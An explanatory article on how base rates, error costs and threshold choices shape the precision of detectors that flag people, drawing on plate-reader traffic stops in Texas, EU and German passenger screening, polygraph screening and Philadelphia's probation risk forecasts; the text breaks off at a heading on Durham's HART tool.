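# Base rates and threshold setting when anomaly detectors nominate people for action

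## What does a detector's threshold decide?

An anomaly detector is software that scores people or events by how far they depart from a normal pattern, or by how closely they resemble a suspicious one. Banks run detectors on card payments, telephone companies on calls, and network administrators on network traffic. Border agencies, police forces and armies run them on people's movements and contacts. They usually do this because there are too many records for staff to read. Bolton and Hand's 2002 review, *Statistical Fraud Detection*, reports that the card company Barclaycard alone carried about 350 million transactions a year in the United Kingdom. The detector ranks the records, and staff look at the top of the list.

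A score has no consequences until somebody picks a threshold. People who score above it are nominated, which means they are sent forward, by name or by location, to a human reviewer or straight to an action such as an audit, a blocked card, a police visit or, in a few cases, a missile strike. Targets are the people the searchers hope to find. The word covers fraudulent claimants and smugglers as well as combatants, and does not imply that anyone uses force. The threshold determines who is nominated, but not whether they are targets.

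### From a licence plate to a search

On 16 March 2022 a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who sells oilfield supplies, for allegedly drifting out of his lane. Deputies held him for more than an hour, searched his truck and found nothing. His dashcam footage later showed that he had not drifted, according to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026). The US Border Patrol had requested the stop. Tau and Burke's Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), describes how such requests come about and covers most of the steps between camera and search.

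Detection starts with data from roadside cameras, which photograph licence plates. Software reads the plate number from each photograph and links it to a place. The Border Patrol chose where to put its own cameras and which outside databases to use, including the Drug Enforcement Administration's and, for a time, those of private companies. Any such choice leaves gaps in the records, which can make a truthful driver seem to be lying. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes an officer's stop of Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties, during a road trip. She had come from New Orleans, but the officer told her he had doubted this because his system had no record of her plate there.

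Next the system has to turn the data into a judgement about the driver. The Border Patrol's software searches plate records for what the agency calls "patterns of life" and flags abnormal routes. Pattern-of-life analysis generally means inferring who someone is or what they do from their movements, contacts and habits over time. Someone had to decide what counts as abnormal, and the agency's criteria have included driving on back roads, driving a rental car and making a short trip to the border region.

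The threshold decides how quick a turnaround or how odd a route must be before the algorithm flags it. Tau and Burke could not establish how the algorithm defines either. Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, and drove back. Reason reports that plate readers flagged his driving pattern, but Tau and Burke report only that federal agents observed the trip, so a person may have picked him out without using a score.

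When the software flags a vehicle, a person inspects the record before anyone acts on it. How good a safeguard this is depends on what the reviewer looks at and what would persuade them to drop the case. The agents who nominated Schott asked for the stop even though they knew that he had met a colleague at the hotel in the morning and that the two had driven on to a business meeting.

The deputy, Joel Babb, then needed a traffic offence, and he later testified that the Texas code contains thousands. When Schott refused to let him search the truck, Babb called for a dog. Body-camera footage shows an officer gesturing upward and the dog putting its paws on the vehicle, which the officer recorded as an alert. The data did not require any of the steps between the camera and the search, and Babb could have written a warning and let Schott go.

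In September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable, based on evidence that the alleged traffic violation never happened and that the stop came from a county policy or custom (Putman, 2026, *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*). Those findings concern the stop itself, the last step in the process, and don't settle how unusual a trip must be before the authorities may single out the driver.

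### Three ways to compute a score

What a high score means depends on how the builders designed the detector.

One kind of detector models a baseline of normal behaviour and measures how far each person or account departs from it. Bolton and Hand give two examples from card spending. A customer's cumulative spending tends to rise in nearly a straight line, so a sudden change of slope is worth checking. Some people use one card for petrol and another for the supermarket, so an unusual purchase on their petrol card can set off an alarm. Researchers call these methods unsupervised because they need no examples of known fraud. This also means they can detect kinds of wrongdoing that nobody has seen before.

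A second design, the supervised model, learns from known cases. Its builders label past records as fraudulent or legitimate and train the model to tell them apart. The model can find only the types of fraud that have already occurred, and some of its labels may be wrong, since a fraud that nobody noticed is labelled legitimate. Labelled cases are also scarce. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey of the technical literature, attributes the shortage to the imbalance between normal records and anomalies, and describes semi-supervised methods that train on a few labelled records and many unlabelled ones.

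Hand-written matching rules need no learning. Axelsson (2000), writing about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls this approach signature detection, in which experts define bad behaviour in advance and the program checks for matches. It detects known attacks quickly and dependably, but it is poor at recognising new ones and needs constant updating. Checking plates against a list of stolen cars is about the simplest case, and Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, counts identifying stolen vehicles among the legitimate uses of plate readers. A rule's wording sets a threshold even if the rule has no visible score. Axelsson points out that a more general signature detects more variants of an attack but also raises more false alarms. Similarly, a rule that flags anyone who returns from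 the border within a day will flag more drivers than one with a six-hour limit.

Real systems combine these designs. The Border Patrol's system matches license plates against "hot lists" and also looks for abnormal routes. Some writers use "anomaly detection" only for the search for departures from the norm, while *Data Quality Assessments* (2026), an overview of methods for checking data, also applies it to detection that uses rules or labelled examples. The wider sense is more useful for studying thresholds because all three designs need them.

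The search for departures measures how unusual behaviour is, which does not establish guilt. *Data Quality Assessments* describes its output as deviations that may be "suspicious or interesting", and the method can show little more than that. Knowles was between jobs and had decided to see the country. Her route included Oregon, Texas and Louisiana, and the officer told her that she had "suspicious travel patterns". The trip was unusual, but it would have been evidence of smuggling only if smugglers make such trips much more often than innocent travellers do, and distance from the average cannot show whether they do. Conversely, a smuggler who keeps a commuter's hours looks normal, and Axelsson warns that a patient intruder may gradually train a self-learning system to treat his activity as normal.

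Stanley complains that newer plate-reader software generates suspicion, whereas police once used the same records to investigate vehicles they already suspected. His complaint applies most to models that look for departures from the norm, which start from no crime and no known offender. A model trained on known cases has somewhat better grounds for suspicion, because resemblance to past offenders is at least some evidence about offending. That evidence is still weak when many innocent people share the resemblance, and the known offenders are only those who were caught. Bolton and Hand, who cover both kinds of model, say that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud with certainty, and they treat the score as a reason to investigate in more detail.

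### Right and wrong flags

A threshold sorts everyone scored into four groups. A target who scores above it is a true positive, and a target who scores below it is a false negative, or miss. A non-target above the threshold is a false positive, or false alarm. A non-target below it is a true negative, and will probably never know they were scored.

Four proportions describe how these groups relate:

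- The base rate is the share of targets among all the people scored.
- The true positive rate is the share of targets that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets. Axelsson calls it the Bayesian detection rate.

The last two are easy to confuse. A false positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags one in every hundred innocent people. The share of flagged people who are innocent can be very different, because it is a percentage of the people on the list, not of all the innocent people in the population.

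Precision also depends on the stage at which it is measured. After the fruitless search of Schott's truck, Babb remarked that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that the sheriff's officers usually find nothing. Taken literally, the remark implies a precision of 10% among searched vehicles, whatever led to the search. A former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that he had an 85% success rate in finding contraband, but only after he had learned which patterns looked suspicious to him, so the figure reflects both the software and his own judgment. A former official from another sector knew of no successful interdiction based on plate patterns alone. These are personal accounts, not measurements, and they do not contradict one another because each man was describing a different group of vehicles.

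### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold flags more targets and more innocent people, and raising it flags fewer of both. In a footnote, Axelsson illustrates the extreme case with a rule that labels everything with a large red nose a clown. The rule finds every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

Suppose a detector scores one million people, of whom 1,000 are targets (a base rate of 0.1%). Its operators can choose among three thresholds.

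| Setting | Threshold | Targets flagged (true positive rate) | Targets missed | Innocent people flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| B | Middle | 60% | 40% | 0.1% |
| C | High | 30% | 70% | 0.01% |

The detector is the same in every row, with the same data and the same scores. Only the cut-off has moved.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from a threshold so high that the detector flags nobody, where both rates are zero, to one so low that it flags everybody, where both are 100%. A straight diagonal between those two points represents guesswork, since flagging half the population at random would flag half the targets and half the innocent people. A useful detector lies above the diagonal. Setting A lies far above it, because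 the detector finds 90% of the targets, while a random draw of 1% of the population would find about 1% of them.

The curve also bends, so lowering the threshold further flags more ordinary people for each additional target. Moving from C to B catches another 30% of the targets and raises the false positive rate by 0.09 percentage points. Moving from B to A catches another 30% but raises the false positive rate by 0.9 points, ten times as much. The most conspicuous targets score highest, so they are caught first. The remaining targets have scores much like those of ordinary people, so any threshold low enough to catch them also flags many ordinary people.

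Better data or a better model can raise the whole curve, so the detector flags more targets at the same false positive rate. A new threshold only moves the detector to a different point on the existing curve. Either change could explain an agency's announcement that its system now finds more offenders, so it is worth asking which one happened.

The right setting depends on how bad each error is and on how many people a rate like 1% amounts to in a population where targets are rare, and the curve shows neither of these.

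### One score, different actions

Suppose three people have the same score from the same detector, and the same chance of being targets. An analyst gives the first a second look, the second has a benefit payment stopped, and the third lives in a country where an air force works from such lists. If the first is innocent, the mistake takes a few minutes of the analyst's time, and the person may never hear of it. If the other two are innocent, the second may miss the rent while waiting for somebody to review the file, and the third may be killed. The evidence is equally strong in each case, but the errors differ in how much harm they do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a check comes before or after it.

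A threshold that suits one of these actions may therefore be far too low for another. An organisation can set a low threshold for a second look, expecting reviewers to discard most flags, but require much stronger evidence before it stops a car or a payment. Problems arise when people use a flag to trigger a more serious action than its threshold can justify.

In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a truck carrying parcels from families in South Carolina to Mexico. The Border Patrol told police in Kingsville, Texas, that the truck could contain contraband, and an officer pulled him over for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He consented to a search, which found no contraband. That should have lowered the suspicion against him, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said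 the money came from customers who were used to paying in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money and the truck. His employer put the legal bill at about $20,000.

Gutierrez Lugo was able to answer the accusation with a lawyer's help. Many drivers in his position cannot, because officers cite a traffic offence and don't mention the tip. Knowles learned why she had been stopped only because the officer chose to tell her. An explanation would come too late to help someone killed because they matched a pattern, so any check on the score has to happen before the strike.

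## Why do searches for rare offenders flag mostly innocent people?

Setting A in the example above catches 90% of the targets and flags only 1% of innocent people. But innocent people outnumber targets by 999 to 1, so 1% of them is still far more people than 90% of the targets. As a result, about eleven in every twelve people it flags are innocent.

### The arithmetic

Setting A flags 900 of the 1,000 targets and 9,990 of the 999,000 other people, so the list has 10,890 names. Precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%. The other settings work out as follows.

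| Setting | Targets flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision | True positive rate ÷ false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 90 |
| B | 600 | 999 | 38% | 600 |
| C | 300 | about 100 | 75% | 3,000 |

The same steps work for any detector. Write b for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. Flagged targets make up b × t of everyone scored, and flagged innocents make up (1 − b) × f, so

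precision = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for converting the chance that a target sets off the alarm into the chance that an alarm was set off by a target. Psychologists and doctors call the result the positive predictive value, and Vrieze's lecture slides, *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, use that name for the same formula.

A second version of the theorem is easier to do in one's head. Divide the flagged targets by the flagged innocents, and the formula becomes

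posterior odds = prior odds × (t ÷ f)

The prior odds are the odds that a person is a target before anyone looks at the score, here 1 to 999. The posterior odds are the odds after the detector flags them. A flag multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. At setting A, the ratio is 90, so the posterior odds are 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11. At setting C, the ratio is 3,000, and the posterior odds are about 3 to 1. The lower the prior odds, the higher the likelihood ratio must be to reach the same posterior odds.

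For half of the flagged people to be targets, the multiplier has to reach 999. A detector that still caught 90% of the targets would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or one innocent person in 1,110, which is about one-eleventh of setting A's rate. Catching more targets hardly helps. If setting A caught all of them, its list would hold 1,000 targets and the same 9,990 innocent people, and precision would rise only to 9%.

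The base rate matters just as much. With setting A's error rates, precision rises to 48% if one person in 100 is a target. If one in 100,000 is, precision falls to 0.09%, or about one target for every 1,100 people flagged. Buyers therefore can't work out how many flags will be right from a vendor's error rates alone, and they often don't know the base rate.

People often neglect base rates when they judge probabilities, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Steve is shy and tidy and has a passion for detail. Most people guess that he is a librarian rather than a farmer, although the United States has more than 20 male farmers for every male librarian. "Librarian" would be the better guess only if the description fit librarians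 more than 20 times as often as it fit farmers. Axelsson uses a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admits surprised him too.

### Cutting scores, network alarms and spies

Psychologists encountered this problem decades before software began scoring people's travel. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) discussed the thresholds that clinicians use to turn a test score into a diagnosis or prediction. They argued that a test is efficient only if it lets clinicians make more correct decisions than they could from the base rate alone.

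When targets are rare, it is hard to be more accurate than someone who flags nobody. In the running example, that person is wrong about 1,000 people and right about the other 99.9%. Setting A misses 100 targets and wrongly flags 9,990 innocent people, so it is right about 99.0%. Setting B is right about 99.86%, which is still slightly worse than flagging nobody. Only setting C is better, at 99.92%. A setting is more accurate than flagging nobody only if its precision is above one half, because every target flagged removes an error and every innocent person flagged adds one.

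Setting A could still be useful, because counting correct decisions treats a missed target and a wrongly flagged innocent person as equally bad, and few people who run searches would accept that. But the comparison does show that high overall accuracy is not a good reason to choose a detector, since a detector can be 99% accurate and still be less accurate than a rule that never flags anyone.

Axelsson applied the argument to computer security. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Only one record in 50,000 then comes from an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are right. With a more realistic 70% detection rate, 58% are right. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about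 2% are right, even with perfect detection.

One security officer might have time to handle 100 false alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, including every detector in his sample that looked for departures from normal behaviour. A few others came close to meeting the requirement. Those results are a quarter of a century old, and his figures for the number of attacks were guesses, so they are weak evidence about current products. His general conclusion that the false alarm rate is the limiting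 factor in detecting rare events has held up better.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies this calculation to people. A committee of scientists reviewed the evidence for the Department of Energy's use of lie detector tests to screen staff at its laboratories. The committee considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, the same base rate as in the running example. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That was better than the research supported, since the median in the laboratory studies was 0.86 and the committee thought real screening would be less accurate.

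With the threshold set to catch most spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail the polygraph test, so precision is 0.5%. With a stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail and precision rises to about 5%, but only 2 spies fail and the other 8 pass. The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of the staff correctly, but declaring everybody loyal would be right 99.9% of the time. The committee called the choice between the two thresholds unacceptable and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

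Failing the sensitive version of the polygraph multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 5, and failing the strict version multiplies them by about 50. Reaching even odds would take a factor of 999. The invented detector in the running example is very good by comparison, and a real one may well do worse.

A pass is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Under the strict threshold, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or about one in 1,250, compared with one in 1,000 among everyone tested. The National Research Council feared that agencies would trust a pass too much and relax their other precautions.

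### What happens to air passengers

The screening of airline passengers in the European Union is a real case with official counts. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send each country's Passenger Information Unit their passenger name records (PNR), which are booking details such as itinerary, means of payment and baggage. The unit's software compares these records with police databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for, and with "pre-determined criteria", which are rules that describe suspicious travel. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), such a rule might pick out passengers who fly on a known drug route after paying cash for a last-minute ticket, or whose luggage does not suit the length of their stay. Staff must review every match before the unit passes it to the police or customs.

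For every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged about 5,900 and staff passed on about 1,100. In 2018 the figures were 2,500 and 400. Staff rejected more than four-fifths of the automatic matches in both years. The system leaves most travellers alone, and the Commission takes the small number of passengers passed on as proof that it is well targeted. But a system that flagged very few people at random would also leave most travellers alone.

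The Commission also reported "tangible results" against terrorism and serious crime. The article *European Commission finds shortcomings in the implementation of the Passenger Name Record* (2020) objects that outsiders cannot verify these results, because the Commission did not publish the evidence it had from member states. The staff document describes individual successes, including the arrest of a murder suspect arriving from Asia, but these cannot show how many flags failed. The Commission's review is still the latest, though its web page *Passenger name record (PNR)* mentions that a new evaluation is in progress. The page also notes that the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in 2022 on condition that governments interpret some of its provisions strictly.

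Germany's federal government publishes more recent and more detailed figures in its answers to questions from members of parliament. The table combines numbers from the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The passenger totals count frequent flyers more than once.

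| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from behaviour patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases that staff confirmed and passed on | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Confirmed cases that concerned objects | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Arrests | 1,525 | 1,556 |

In 2025 the software produced one case for roughly every 716 passengers, and staff confirmed 41% of the cases. Confirmation mostly means that the passenger or object really is the one in the database, not that the passenger is a terrorist or a trafficker, so the 41% is not the precision of passenger screening. About three-quarters of the confirmed cases concerned objects, and the government has no figures on what happened in those cases. In the rest, officers found the right person and took action 12,819 times. The most common action was an open check, and about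 one in eight actions was an arrest.

Database matches account for 98% of the cases, but they are a different sort of search. The police start with a known name, and innocent people are flagged mainly because they share that name. The 4,615 cases from behaviour patterns are much closer to anomaly detection. Germany had 83 such patterns running in October 2025, most of them for the federal police, but the government does not say how many of the resulting cases survived review, so nobody can calculate the patterns' precision from these figures.

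Critics sometimes use the wrong denominator. heise online's *BKA*, a news report on the 2024 figures, compares 1,525 arrests with 548 million records and finds a very low success rate. That ratio mostly reflects how many people fly. It would be tiny even if every flag had led to an arrest, because nearly all the records are of passengers the software never flagged.

Austria's early results look worse. From February to mid-May 2019, according to epicenter.works, the system there produced about 490 hits a day, and staff confirmed 51 matches in total. Even ten weeks at that rate would produce 34,300 hits, so fewer than one in 600 was confirmed. Staff at the airport intervened in only 30 cases, so nearly all of the false hits must have gone no further than a reviewer. The group's own figures therefore don't support its conclusion that the system exposes thousands of innocent passengers to police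 investigations or refusal of entry.

### Can a better search avoid the problem?

epicenter.works calls the shortage of genuine hits a mathematical problem that persists even when accuracy improves. This is too strong. Setting C has a precision of 75% with one target per thousand people, and any search will do as well if its evidence multiplies the odds by enough. The practical difficulty is finding evidence that strong.

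One response is to search fewer people, which is roughly what the Department of Energy did after the polygraph report. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes a cut in the number of employees to be tested, from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, with the tests reserved for the most sensitive posts. Narrowing the search helps only if targets are more common in the smaller group, so testing a random tenth of the staff would not change the base rate.

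Suppose that only the 1,000 of the 10,000 imaginary employees who hold sensitive posts are tested, and that 5 of the 10 spies are among them. The base rate in this group is 0.5%, five times the rate among all employees. The sensitive version of the test would fail 4 spies and about 159 loyal employees, so precision would rise from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but 39 out of 40 people who failed would still be loyal, and the 5 spies in ordinary jobs would not be tested.

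Another response is to test the flagged people again. Suppose everyone on setting A's list takes a second test, which also catches 90% of targets and flags 1% of innocent people. If its errors are independent of the first test's errors, it flags 810 of the 900 targets and only about 100 of the 9,990 innocent people. Precision rises from 8% to 89%. Each test multiplies the odds by 90, so prior odds of 1 to 999 become about 8 to 1 after both. However, the second test misses 90 targets that the first one caught.

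The two ratios can be multiplied only if the tests are independent among innocent people and also among targets. An innocent person who fails the first test must be no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second, and the same must hold for targets. Suppose instead that the second test flags 30% of the innocents already on the list, because whatever made them look odd the first time makes them look odd again. The new list then has 810 targets and 2,997 innocents, and precision is only 21%. If the second test repeated every mistake of the first, precision would stay at 8%.

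The value of a review depends on whether it adds new evidence. When a passenger has the same name as a wanted man, a date of birth can settle whether they are the same person, and it is independent of the name match. A reviewer who reads the same odd booking that triggered a behaviour rule is likely to find it odd too. An officer who saw only the list of places on Grace Knowles's road trip had no independent reason to doubt the software, but her explanation of the trip would have been new evidence.

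The European Commission describes a case in which a second look was more useful. A rule flagged a passenger as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp. Analysts then checked the passenger's travel history and found many earlier trips to the same place, with attempts to hide the destination. The authorities later confirmed that the passenger belonged to a violent extremist organisation. The history also came from travel records, so it was not wholly separate evidence, but repeated concealment is much harder to explain innocently than one unusual booking.

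Targets can also defeat two tests in the same way. A spy who has learned to control the bodily reactions that a polygraph measures may pass it twice. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining different screening methods in sequence, but it found no serious research on this in security screening. Doctors can often follow a crude test with a more accurate one, but the committee pointed out that no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph.

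A list that is mostly wrong may still be a good place to look, and this is the best argument for using it. A reviewer working through setting A's list finds a target in about one file in twelve, compared with one in a thousand among files picked at random. If each file takes ten minutes, the whole list takes about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Precision of 8% may be acceptable if the reviewer has good independent evidence and nothing happens to the people whose files are closed.

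Passenger screening partly fits that description. Germany's unit has 100 posts and reviewed about 247,000 cases in 2025, and most passengers whose cases it dropped presumably never heard about them. But the review still does some harm. The European Commission considers a false match a greater interference with a passenger's rights than merely storing the data, because a match draws staff's attention to the record.

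Polygraph screening fits it much less well. The National Research Council advised that, if agencies used the test at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be the basis for a decision about someone's job. But an investigation burdens a loyal employee, and the committee warned that agencies could lose skilled people who were falsely suspected or feared they would be. At the sensitive setting, investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for every spy they found, while giving every case the same care.

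## How do the costs of the two errors fix a threshold?

Investigating 200 loyal employees to catch one spy may be worthwhile if the spy is passing on weapon designs, but few people would accept investigating as many to catch one person who cheats on expenses. The two cases differ in their cost ratio, which is how many times worse it is to miss one target than to flag one innocent person. Once someone chooses this ratio, a short calculation converts it into a threshold.

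A better detector doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, points out that algorithms that pick airline passengers for extra screening or for a watch list give overlapping scores to dangerous and harmless people, however accurate the algorithms are. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, the psychologist Swets (1992) recommends using techniques from decision analysis to find a threshold that suits the situation. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the computer scientist Elkan (2001) gives a general principle for software that sorts cases into classes, which is that it should choose the class with the lowest expected cost, given how probable each class is.

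### The expected-cost rule

Let the harm of flagging one innocent person be one unit, and write r for the cost ratio, so that missing one target costs r units. Correct decisions cost nothing. Now take someone whose probability of being a target is p. Flagging them does harm only if they are innocent, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Leaving them alone does harm only if they are a target, so the expected cost is p × r. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

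p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If missing a target is as bad as flagging an innocent person, the cost ratio r is 1, and flagging a person requires that they be more likely than not to be a target. Meehl and Rosen had this case in mind when they counted correct decisions. If a miss is twice as bad, the required probability is 33%. At 20 times as bad it is 4.8%, and at 100 times it is about 1%, so a high cost ratio justifies flagging people who are almost certainly innocent.

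The table applies three cost ratios to the running example of one million people and 1,000 targets. Each total is the number of missed targets multiplied by the cost ratio, plus the number of innocent people flagged.

| Setting | Targets missed | Innocent people flagged | Total cost at ratio 2 | Total cost at ratio 20 | Total cost at ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 9,990 | 10,190 | 11,990 | 19,990 |
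| B | 400 | 999 | 1,799 | 8,999 | 40,999 |
| C | 700 | about 100 | 1,500 | 14,100 | 70,100 |

C has the lowest cost at a ratio of 2, B at 20 and A at 100. Two agencies with the same detector and population could reasonably choose settings that differ a hundredfold in how many innocent people they flag.

### Marginal precision

Marginal precision explains these results. It is the share of targets among the extra people flagged when the threshold is lowered. Going from C to B adds 1,199 people to the list, including 300 targets, for a marginal precision of 25%. Going from B to A adds 9,291 people, also including 300 targets, for a marginal precision of about 3%.

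At a cost ratio of 2, adding people is worthwhile only if they have at least a 33% chance of being targets. The people added by moving from C to B have a 25% chance, so the agency should stay at C. At a ratio of 20, the required chance falls to 4.8%, which justifies moving to B but not to A. At a ratio of 100, moving to A is also worthwhile, even though the people it adds have only a 3% chance. The break-even ratios are about 3 for moving from C to B and about 30 for moving from B to A.

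Judging a setting by the precision of its whole list can lead to the wrong choice. At a cost ratio of 20, an official might approve setting A because 8% of the people on its list are targets, which is more than 4.8%. But that 8% is an average that includes the 1,599 people whom setting B would also flag. Flagging the other 9,291 raises the total cost from 8,999 to 11,990.

The 3% is also an average. People just below B's threshold are more likely to be targets than people just above A's, so at a ratio of 20, an agency that could choose any threshold would probably do best with one a little below B's.

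### Where the base rate comes in

Kaivanto and Steel (2019) apply signal detection theory, the study of how to tell signals from noise, to a philosophical debate about how far values should influence standards of evidence. They conclude that setting a threshold requires knowing the base rate. The expected-cost rule is consistent with this conclusion because p already includes the base rate, even though the formula for the threshold, 1 ÷ (1 + r), does not.

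When a detector produces a raw score, such as 740 suspicion points out of 1,000, instead of a probability, the agency has to account for the base rate itself. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a flag is worthwhile when the posterior odds are better than 1 to r, where r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a wrong flag. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the evidence about a person must therefore have a likelihood ratio above 999 ÷ r, or about 50 at a cost ratio of 20. If targets become ten times rarer, the likelihood ratio must be above about 500, and C replaces B as the setting with the lowest total cost. Staying at B then makes sense only if a miss is at least 30 times as bad as a wrong flag. An agency that moves a detector to a population with fewer targets and keeps the same cut-off therefore unintentionally changes the cost ratio that the cut-off implies.

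Designers can make a similar mistake when they weight error rates instead of individual errors. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) choose thresholds by adding up a weighted share of targets missed, a weighted share of innocent people flagged and a penalty for unequal treatment of groups. If one person in a thousand is a target, equal weights on the two shares treat one missed target as equivalent to 999 wrongly flagged innocent people, because missing one target raises the first share as much as flagging 999 innocent people raises the second.

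### What the rule assumes

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A score of 10% is calibrated if about 10% of the people who receive it are targets. If only 2% of them are, an agency with a cost ratio of 20 would wrongly flag them all, because their score is above its 4.8% threshold but the actual rate is below it.

The costs must also be consistent with each other. Elkan warns against "economically incoherent" costs. For example, a benefits office that records stolen money as a cost of missing a fraud, and also as a gain from catching one, counts the same money twice and will set its threshold too low.

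Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) notes that the cost of an error can differ from case to case, just as probabilities do, so one cost ratio need not apply to everybody. Suppose that wrongly holding up a card payment costs a bank £10 in staff time and lost goodwill, while missing a fraud costs it the full payment. For a £50 payment, the cost ratio is 5 and the bank should act when the chance of fraud reaches 17%. For a £5,000 payment, the ratio is 500 and the threshold falls to 0.2%. Such calculations are now routine, and the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, includes an example based on Elkan's paper.

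The rule depends on two further assumptions that are harder to satisfy. The first is that harms are additive, so that a thousand wrong flags are exactly a thousand times as bad as one. The second is that flagging a target prevents the harm that missing them would have allowed.

### Ten to one in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department is one of the few agencies whose officials have put a number on the cost ratio. From 2005 it worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including Richard Berk and Geoffrey Barnes, to forecast which people under its supervision would commit serious crimes. They used random forests, a method that combines the classifications of hundreds of decision trees. The builders make the trees more or less likely to classify someone as high risk by changing the mix of past cases used to train each tree, so they needed a cost ratio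 before they could build the model. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, describes choosing the ratio as a decision for agency officials, not statisticians.

The early forecasts covered only murder and attempted murder. Administrators agreed that missing a future killer was about ten times as bad as wrongly identifying someone as one. They weren't very worried about wrong identifications because they thought the main loss was the cost of extra services. About 1.1% of the department's cases led to a charge of murder or attempted murder within two years. In a sample of 30,000 cases, the model flagged 1,901, of which 137 were correct.

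The department then widened the definition of a high-risk offender to include anyone who would be charged with aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) reports that the department's leaders again proposed a ratio of ten to one. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise, and most of them were not in fact high-risk.

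The expected-cost rule helps to explain why, since a ratio of 10 means flagging anyone with more than a 9.1% chance of serious offending. In the data behind the department's final model, 9.7% of all cases led to a serious charge within two years, so an official who knew only the base rate would have had to flag every probationer. The same ratio had been workable for murder because murder was much rarer.

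The leaders had estimated that they could give intensive supervision to about 15% of cases, and the researchers adjusted the ratio until the forecasts roughly fitted that limit. The final model flagged 18,812 of 119,935 cases, or 15.7%, and was right about 7,112 of them. The limit also influenced what counted as a target. Adding burglary and simple assault to the list of serious crimes, or forecasting five years ahead instead of two, would have made the high-risk group larger, so the department did neither. When Singh and colleagues tested their own method on several datasets, the limit on how many people an agency could deal with also determined the threshold in over 80% of the configurations, whatever ethical weights they had chosen.

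Barnes and Hyatt calculate the final cost ratio as 2.6 by dividing the model's 11,700 false positives by its 4,468 misses. That figure measures the balance of errors, which is different from the cost ratio in the expected-cost rule. Setting B in the running example produces 2.5 false positives for every miss, yet it has the lowest expected cost of the three settings for any cost ratio from about 3 to about 30. The cost ratio implied by a threshold depends on the marginal precision among the last people flagged, which can't be calculated from total error counts. Philadelphia's leaders may still have believed that a miss was ten times as bad as a false positive but lacked the staff to act on that belief.

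The balance between the two errors also shifted on new data. Among the cases used to build it, the final model appeared to identify 61% of those that led to serious charges, but it identified 35% when Barnes and Hyatt tried it on cases from 2001.

### HART in Durham

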